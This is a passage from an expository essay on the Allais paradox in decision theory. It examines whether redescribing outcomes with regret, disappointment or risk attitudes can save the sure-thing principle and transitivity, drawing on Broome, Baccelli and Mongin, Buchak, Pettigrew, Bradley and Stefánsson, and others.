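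Dreier could accept one side of the dilemma, that Herb is rational. Broome could accept the other, that a further theory is needed, since he does not think that rationality is only consistency.

Filipović also asks what people would gain by having transitive preferences over finely described outcomes. A common defence of transitivity is the money pump. If Herb owns Fiat shares, he will pay a little to exchange them for Volkswagen shares, a little more to exchange those for Renault shares, and more again to get the Fiat shares back. He ends up where he started, with less money. Redescription does not protect Maurice from this. He pays to go to Rome instead of the mountains, and then pays to stay at home instead of going to Rome. When someone offers him the mountains again, staying at home becomes cowardly, so he pays to go.

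Broome considered this unfair, "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to him", because the new offer makes staying at home worse. Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't, and that consistent preferences should prevent this kind of loss. If so, money pumps support transitivity only for things that people can exchange, and nobody can exchange "home, having turned down Rome". The practical danger may also be small. Filipović cites a 2016 review in which Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig examined more than 100 studies and found no evidence that people who violated the axioms fell victim to money pumps.

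### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović proposes describing outcomes only by what people can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Staying at home is then the same outcome whatever the alternative was. An outcome's history can still count if it does not depend on the rejected alternative, so $100 stolen differs from $100 received as a gift. But winning nothing after turning down a sure prize is not a different outcome from winning nothing otherwise, so the common pair of Allais preferences violates the sure-thing principle.

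That need not make the Allais chooser irrational, because Filipović no longer treats the axioms as universal. He argues mainly about transitivity, but says that redescription raises the same problem for the other axioms. When some considerations matter only in some pairings, people may do better with a different method, such as Herbert Simon's satisficing. This means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If home, Rome and the mountains are all acceptable to Maurice, he can take the first one offered instead of repeatedly switching between them.

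This proposal keeps the axioms strict where they apply, but someone must decide where they apply. Herb wants only a good return, so transitivity should presumably apply to his investments. He could answer that his hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen is a separate consideration. Dismissing it would require the kind of judgement about feelings that made outside rules difficult to defend. Filipović suggests following Gigerenzer, who judges methods of choice by measures such as accuracy and efficiency. That could work for shares, whose returns anyone can check. In a single choice between Safe 1 and Risky 1, it is harder to see what would count as good performance apart from how much the person values the results.

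### Evidence about regret

Dreier suggested asking people whether they distinguish the outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin think this might work for a guest choosing a slice of cake, but not for someone facing Allais's choices. The theorist must establish that people distinguish the outcomes as the theorist does, and that they rank them as the theorist supposes. A guest, for example, may know what politeness requires and ignore it. Someone facing Allais's choices may not accept, or even understand, a table with two kinds of zero. People more readily say that they avoided Risky 1 for fear of regret, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that this fear can affect preferences without regret becoming part of an outcome. They also doubt that experiments could settle the matter.

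Experiments can still test whether regret influences the choices at all. In *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox*, Bertoux, Cova and colleagues (2014) compared 14 people who had a form of dementia that damages a brain region involved in regret with 13 Alzheimer's patients and 12 healthy people. Everyone answered 12 pairs of questions about imaginary investments, half about gains and half about losses. In one pair, they chose between $10,000 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of $15,000, and separately between a 10 per cent chance of $10,000 and a 9 per cent chance of $15,000. As with Allais's own gambles, independence requires the same choice both times, which here means choosing the same prize.

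The patients with frontotemporal dementia switched in Allais's direction much less often than either of the other groups (F(2, 36) = 10.5, p < 0.001). They did not seem to be answering at random, because in simple control questions about gains they chose the better investment 75 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the healthy participants.

In a second task, the researchers told participants what the other investment would have paid and asked how happy they were with their own result. If the dementia patients had switched less because they felt less regret, the missed result should have affected them less, but Bertoux and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in its overall effect. The patients may feel regret once they see what they missed but fail to anticipate it. Or they may have lost the usual attraction to near-certain gains, since they took the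 risky investment in 40 per cent of these choices, against 14 per cent for healthy participants and 9 per cent for Alzheimer's patients. That would support Allais's appeal to certainty, which does not require two kinds of zero outcome.

Petit, Tcherkassof and Gassmann (2011), in *Anticipated regret and self-esteem in the Allais paradox*, tested a more specific prediction in an internet experiment with students and imaginary money. They reasoned that if fear of regret explains the attraction of certainty, people with low self-esteem should choose the safer option more often than others when it guarantees a prize, but not when both options are risky. One of their findings was that economics students conformed to expected utility theory more than other social science students did. Their training could explain this as easily as a difference in regret.

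Two findings reported in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) are harder to reconcile with regret. More people choose as expected utility theory requires when the experimenter displays the shared outcome, on balls 12–100, in a separate column. This display changes neither the prizes nor their probabilities, so the paper's regret formula gives the same answer with or without it. The common pattern also disappears when the experimenter adds the same large sum to every prize, including the zeros. A person who gambles and loses has still turned down a larger sure prize, so some reason for regret remains, though the regret may hurt less with a large sum in hand. The added sum also removes any chance of ending up with nothing, but a dislike of ending up with nothing cannot by itself produce the common pattern under expected utility theory, because it lowers the utility of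 both zeros equally.

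## Checking whether a full account of regret or risk gives the Allais choices

A rule for telling outcomes apart can allow regret into an outcome's description without showing whether regret produces the common pair of choices. Baccelli and Mongin make that question the main test of redescription, and they criticize the usual reply to Allais on three grounds. First, the reply is incomplete, because it adds regret to only one box of the ball table. Second, it saves the sure-thing principle only vacuously, because the principle no longer connects the two choices. Third, it is disconnected from decision theory, where economists have developed exact theories of regret and disappointment since the 1980s.

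The charge of vacuity is the most debatable. Baccelli and Mongin want the principle, applied to well-described outcomes, to require anyone who takes Safe 1 to take Risky 2 as well. But consistency axioms usually permit choices without requiring them, and someone defending the common pair as rational may only need to show that it is permitted. Someone who says that regret explains the pair does need to show that regret yields it, and the other two charges matter more to that claim.

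### Regret on every ball

Someone who takes Safe 1 and sees ball 5 come up has won 100 million but missed 500 million, and may regret it. The complete table has to include this:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe 1 | 100, missing 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Risky 1 | 500 | 0, missing 100 | 100 |
| Safe 2 | 100, missing 500 | 100 | 0 |
| Risky 2 | 500 | 0, missing 100 | 0 |

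Formal theories of regret compare the two options ball by ball, which makes the regrets the same in both choices. Baccelli and Mongin illustrate this with the minimax-regret rule, under which a person chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. With the earlier utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for 100 million and 1.2 for 500 million, and regret measured by the utility missed, the largest regret is 0.2 for either safe option and 1 for either risky one, so the person chooses the safe option both times. If 500 million has a utility of 5, the largest regret is 4 for either safe option and still 1 for either risky one, so the person chooses the risky option both times.

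Averaging the regrets does not give the Allais choices either. Suppose that missing an amount of utility m reduces an outcome's value by 2m², so that regret grows faster than the amount missed. In both choices, regret lowers the value of the safe option by 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008 and that of the risky one by 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Safe 1 then beats Risky 1 by 0.992 to 0.990, and Safe 2 beats Risky 2 by 0.102 to 0.100. The margin is the same because balls 12–100 bring no regret in either choice.

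Someone who loses with Risky 2 may be consoled that Safe 2 would very probably have paid nothing too. This consolation comes from the other balls, which these theories of regret leave out of the comparison.

### Separate draws

The regret theory that the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982 can produce the common pair. Baccelli and Mongin trace this to a special assumption, that the two options depend on independent draws, as if each had its own urn. In the first choice this makes no difference, because Safe 1 pays 100 million whatever happens. In the second it changes which results can occur together:

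| Safe 2 pays | Risky 2 pays | Probability with one urn | Probability with two urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 0.089 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.801 |

With two urns, a person who takes Safe 2 has an 8.9 per cent chance of winning nothing while Risky 2 pays 500 million. The same invented rule deducts 2 × 1.2² = 2.88 for that outcome. The value of Safe 2 falls to about −0.147 and that of Risky 2 to −0.078, so the person now takes Safe 1 and Risky 2.

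The fear of missing 500 million drives the second choice here, but it played no part in the story about ball 11. The explanation also depends on how people picture the gambles. Allais stated only probabilities, so people can picture two urns. The theory does not explain why someone who studies the ball table, which shows a single draw, still makes the common pair of choices. But it may explain why more people conform to expected utility theory when an experimenter displays the shared outcome in its own column, since the column suggests one draw.

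Baccelli and Mongin describe the two-urn result as a failure of the sure-thing principle. More exactly, the principle no longer connects the choices, because changing a shared outcome does not turn the first choice into the second. The two choices together still violate independence, which concerns only the probabilities of the prizes.

### Disappointment

Disappointment depends on how a result compares with what the same option would have paid on other balls. Baccelli and Mongin use a simplified version of Bell's 1988 theory, in which the utility of winning x is u(x) − d(expected winnings − x). The function d measures disappointment and grows with the shortfall. The expected winnings are 0.10 × 500 + 0.89 × 100 = 139 million from Risky 1, 50 million from Risky 2 and 11 million from Safe 2. Winning nothing on ball 11 therefore falls 139 million short of expectation with Risky 1 but 50 million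 short with Risky 2, so the two zeros differ in the way redescription requires.

Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a very prudent person, who picks the option with the better worst case, will choose Safe 1 and Risky 2, but on their figures this person would choose Safe 2 over Risky 2. The worst case with Safe 2 is winning nothing after expecting 11 million, which is better than the worst case with Risky 2, winning nothing after expecting 50 million.

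The theory can still yield the common pair if people maximise the average of these utilities. With the utilities used above, Safe 1 wins the first choice if

0.89 d(39) + 0.01 d(139) > 0.01,

and Risky 2 wins the second if

0.90 d(50) − 0.89 d(11) < 0.01.

The term d(39) appears because winning 100 million with Risky 1 falls 39 million short of the expected winnings. Both conditions hold for someone who isn't disappointed by shortfalls of up to 50 million but loses 1.5 in utility from a shortfall of 139 million. If disappointment is proportional to the shortfall, they hold only when each missing million reduces utility by between about 0.000277 and 0.000284. Whether disappointment gives the Allais choices therefore depends largely on how it grows with the shortfall.

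Taking disappointment into account violates the sure-thing principle when outcomes are sums of money. Replacing 100 million with nothing on balls 12–100 lowers the risky option's expected winnings from 139 to 50 million, which changes how bad it is to draw ball 11. Baccelli and Mongin present this as a dilemma, because disappointment gives the common pair of choices but violates the principle, while ball-by-ball regret satisfies the principle but doesn't give that pair.

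A defender of redescription can accept all of this. On this view, "nothing, 139 million short" and "nothing, 50 million short" are different outcomes, and a person who ranks options by the average utility of such outcomes is maximising expected utility. The dilemma is decisive only against someone who wanted to keep the sure-thing principle for sums of money, which defenders of redescription gave up at the start. Schwarz, who considers the dispute largely verbal, would build models this way, keeping the simple expected utility rule and restricting the utility function. He grants, however, that Baccelli and Mongin may be right to call this "utterly unpractical" for regret.

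### Prospects that nobody could face

The sure-thing principle still imposes requirements when outcomes are finely described, and some of them are strange. In Savage's theory, any way of assigning outcomes to states counts as an option, and a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Broome calls this the "rectangular field assumption". If "nothing, 139 million short of expectation" is an outcome, there must be an option that gives it whichever of the 100 balls is drawn, even though someone who is certain to win nothing does not expect 139 million.

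"Nothing, having turned down a sure 100 million" causes similar trouble. A person could guarantee this outcome by choosing a sure nothing over a sure 100 million. But no option could give it on some balls and plain nothing on the others, because whether a sure prize was available does not depend on which ball is drawn. Nor could anyone choose between guarantees of this outcome and of plain nothing, since taking either would mean turning down the sure 100 million.

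Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, explains why the theory cannot easily do without such options. To find an outcome's utility, one adjusts the odds of a gamble, like the earlier coin toss between 100 million and a regretful nothing, until the person is indifferent between the gamble and the outcome. Sugden infers that in Savage's theory an outcome's description may not mention the option chosen or the options rejected. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms need their own version of the assumption, so switching to lotteries does not avoid the restriction.

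Transitivity is appealing only if an outcome's description includes everything that matters to the person, but Savage's framework excludes some of those things. Sugden concludes that one cannot defend transitivity as a requirement of rationality within this framework, and adds that the argument also applies to the sure-thing principle.

Broome saw the difficulty too. According to Sugden, he argued that a preference with no bearing on any conceivable choice can be a judgement about overall goodness, which a person reaches by deliberating about what is really the case. Savage, by contrast, wanted decisions, "not ... response to introspective questions", to settle what people prefer. Broome's argument works best when two outcomes differ in a feeling. One can judge how bad a certain amount of misery would be if it came with every ball, whatever its cause. It is much harder to judge how good it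 would be to fall 139 million short of an expectation that one could not have had. Defenders of redescription could leave such prospects out, but they would then need another way to derive expected utility from preferences.

### Risk as a feature of the whole gamble

Some people might make Allais's choices without any of these feelings. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes a hypothetical person who cares only about money when evaluating outcomes and still has the common pair of preferences. This person could care about how a gamble's chances are spread across its outcomes, as Allais himself thought.

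Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility represents this attitude directly. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement in utility, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak uses the example of Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p², so improvements count for less unless they are certain. Suppose Rhoda values 500 million at twice 100 million. Safe 1 is worth 1 to her and Risky 1 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. Safe 2 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and Risky 2 is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. She therefore chooses Safe 1 and Risky 2, the common pair. With the same utilities for money, the simple regret account needed a regret nine times as large as the value of 100 million to give these choices.

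Buchak argued that redescribing outcomes cannot make Rhoda an expected utility maximiser. If the theorist describes outcomes very finely and sets no limits on their utilities, Rhoda's preferences will fit any number of utility functions and any probabilities. If the theorist uses coarser descriptions or limits the utilities enough to prevent this, no consistent assignment of utilities fits her preferences.

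The philosopher Richard Pettigrew found a way between these in 2015. He needed one because he had argued that only expected utility maximisers are rational. Compared with a maximiser's estimates of what the options are worth, the estimates of people like Rhoda are, taken together, further from the truth however things turn out. Consider two bets, one on heads and one on tails, each worth 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses. Rhoda values each at 25, while an expected utility maximiser values each at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 6,250 for Rhoda and 5,000 for the maximiser. As Buchak notes, this does not mean that Rhoda will choose an option that is worse in every state. But if Pettigrew can redescribe her as maximising expected utility, her choices can still be rational.

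Pettigrew's method pairs each outcome with the gamble that it belongs to. It then takes the amount that all outcomes of a given utility contribute together to the gamble's risk-weighted value, and divides by their total probability. Buchak works through a gamble with utilities 3, 5, 5 and 6 and probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4:

- The outcome with utility 3 contributes (1² − 0.7²) × 3 = 1.53, and dividing by 0.3 gives 5.1.
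- The two outcomes with utility 5 contribute (0.7² − 0.4²) × 5 = 1.65, and dividing by 0.3 gives 5.5 each.
- The outcome with utility 6 contributes 0.4² × 6 = 0.96, and dividing by 0.4 gives 2.4.

The ordinary expected value of the new numbers is 4.14, which equals Rhoda's risk-weighted value for the gamble. The theorist must group the two middle outcomes, because otherwise their new utilities depend on which is ranked first, although neither is better than the other. The first and second outcomes would have utilities of 6 and 4.5 if the first were ranked first, and 5 and 6.5 if the second were. Buchak accepts that Pettigrew has solved the problem of consistency.

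Her reply is that the new utilities make no sense as a record of what Rhoda prefers. The best outcome, at 2.4, now ranks below the worst, at 5.1. That might be tolerable, since a finely described outcome includes its place in the gamble. But the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, and moving it changes the ranking:

| Original utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 6 | 5.1, 5.5, 5.5, 2.4 |
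| 0, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 2.2, 2.2, 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 0, 1 | −3.4, 0, 0, 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences between gambles, yet the best outcome ranks last in the first row, second in the next and first in the third. If there is a fact about which finely described outcome Rhoda prefers, we cannot learn it from these numbers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to combine Pettigrew's method with Broome's rule, which depends on preferences between such outcomes. It is less serious for a theorist who treats utilities purely as a way to summarise choices between gambles.

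### Letting value depend on what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson think Buchak's theory misses what Allais's example has in common with a problem the economist Peter Diamond described in 1967. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either. But the expected utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of the two results, so it cannot be higher than both. Buchak's formula has the same limitation, because it never values a gamble above its best prize.

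In both examples, what might have happened affects the value of what does happen. The patient who dies had a chance, and the losing gambler could have had a sure prize. Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish two assumptions that rule this out. The first, which they call separability, is the condition behind independence and the sure-thing principle. It makes the value of what would happen on heads independent of what would happen on tails. The second, ethical actualism, is the view that only what actually happens matters. The economist Paul Samuelson defended separability by arguing that heads and tails cannot both come up, so neither result should affect the value of the other. Broome cited this argument with approval. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that it supports ethical actualism, which does not by itself imply separability.

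Bradley and Stefánsson extend Jeffrey's theory with propositions about what would have happened otherwise. Winning nothing can then be worse if one would have won 100 million by choosing differently, so a person with Allais's or Diamond's preferences can maximise average value in Jeffrey's sense. Jeffrey's theory excludes the impossible proposition, so nobody has to rank a guaranteed shortfall from an impossible expectation. They prove that, given Jeffrey's other assumptions, a person maximises expected utility if and only if their preferences satisfy separability and ethical actualism. They consider both unreasonable as general requirements and conclude that rational people need not maximise expected utility. Broome includes the regret or unfairness in the outcome and keeps expected utility theory, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson treat it as a relation between what happened and what did not.

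Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, to outcomes that record which option the person chose and what every option would have given. A doctor can then, for example, count killing a patient with a new drug as worse than failing to save one by withholding it. The usual expected utility theorem holds for these more detailed outcomes.

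Koch and colleagues test the approach on a simpler relative of Allais's choices. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. In terms of money, the second pair is the first pair with a 75 per cent chance of nothing mixed in, so the preferences violate independence. They do not violate it in terms of the larger outcomes, because each of these includes the option chosen, so the two gambles no longer share a common part. The axiom is again satisfied because it does not apply to the pair, as Baccelli and Mongin complained. But Koch and colleagues also supply a regret formula from Bell that produces both choices if the draws are independent. At the setting they mention, winning nothing when the other option paid $3,000 is as bad as losing about $8,100, although the formula still produces both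 choices when that regret is equivalent to losing little more than $1,000.

The axioms also require people to rank policies that depend on results nobody could know in advance, and compare policies across different populations. Koch and colleagues point out that some of these comparisons are real choices, such as when a government can fund a programme in only one of two cities. That answers part of Sugden's worry, but nobody could carry out a policy that requires knowing how each patient would fare under every treatment.

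Consistency over the larger outcomes does not guarantee consistent choices between sums of money. In one of their examples, lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9, lottery B pays 1, 6 or 8, and lottery C pays 3, 5 or 7, each with equal probability. If the draws are independent, A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. Someone who cares only about doing better than the rejected option will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Koch and colleagues consider such preferences when one utility function covers all pairwise choices. They show that transitivity is guaranteed for every possible correlation between the lotteries only if the part of the utility that depends on the rejected outcome is the same for both options. That part then cancels out, leaving expected utility for money, which rules out the Allais choices. *Regret theory, Allais'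 Paradox, and Savage's omelet* identifies a single form of regret function that keeps preferences transitive, but only for independent lotteries.
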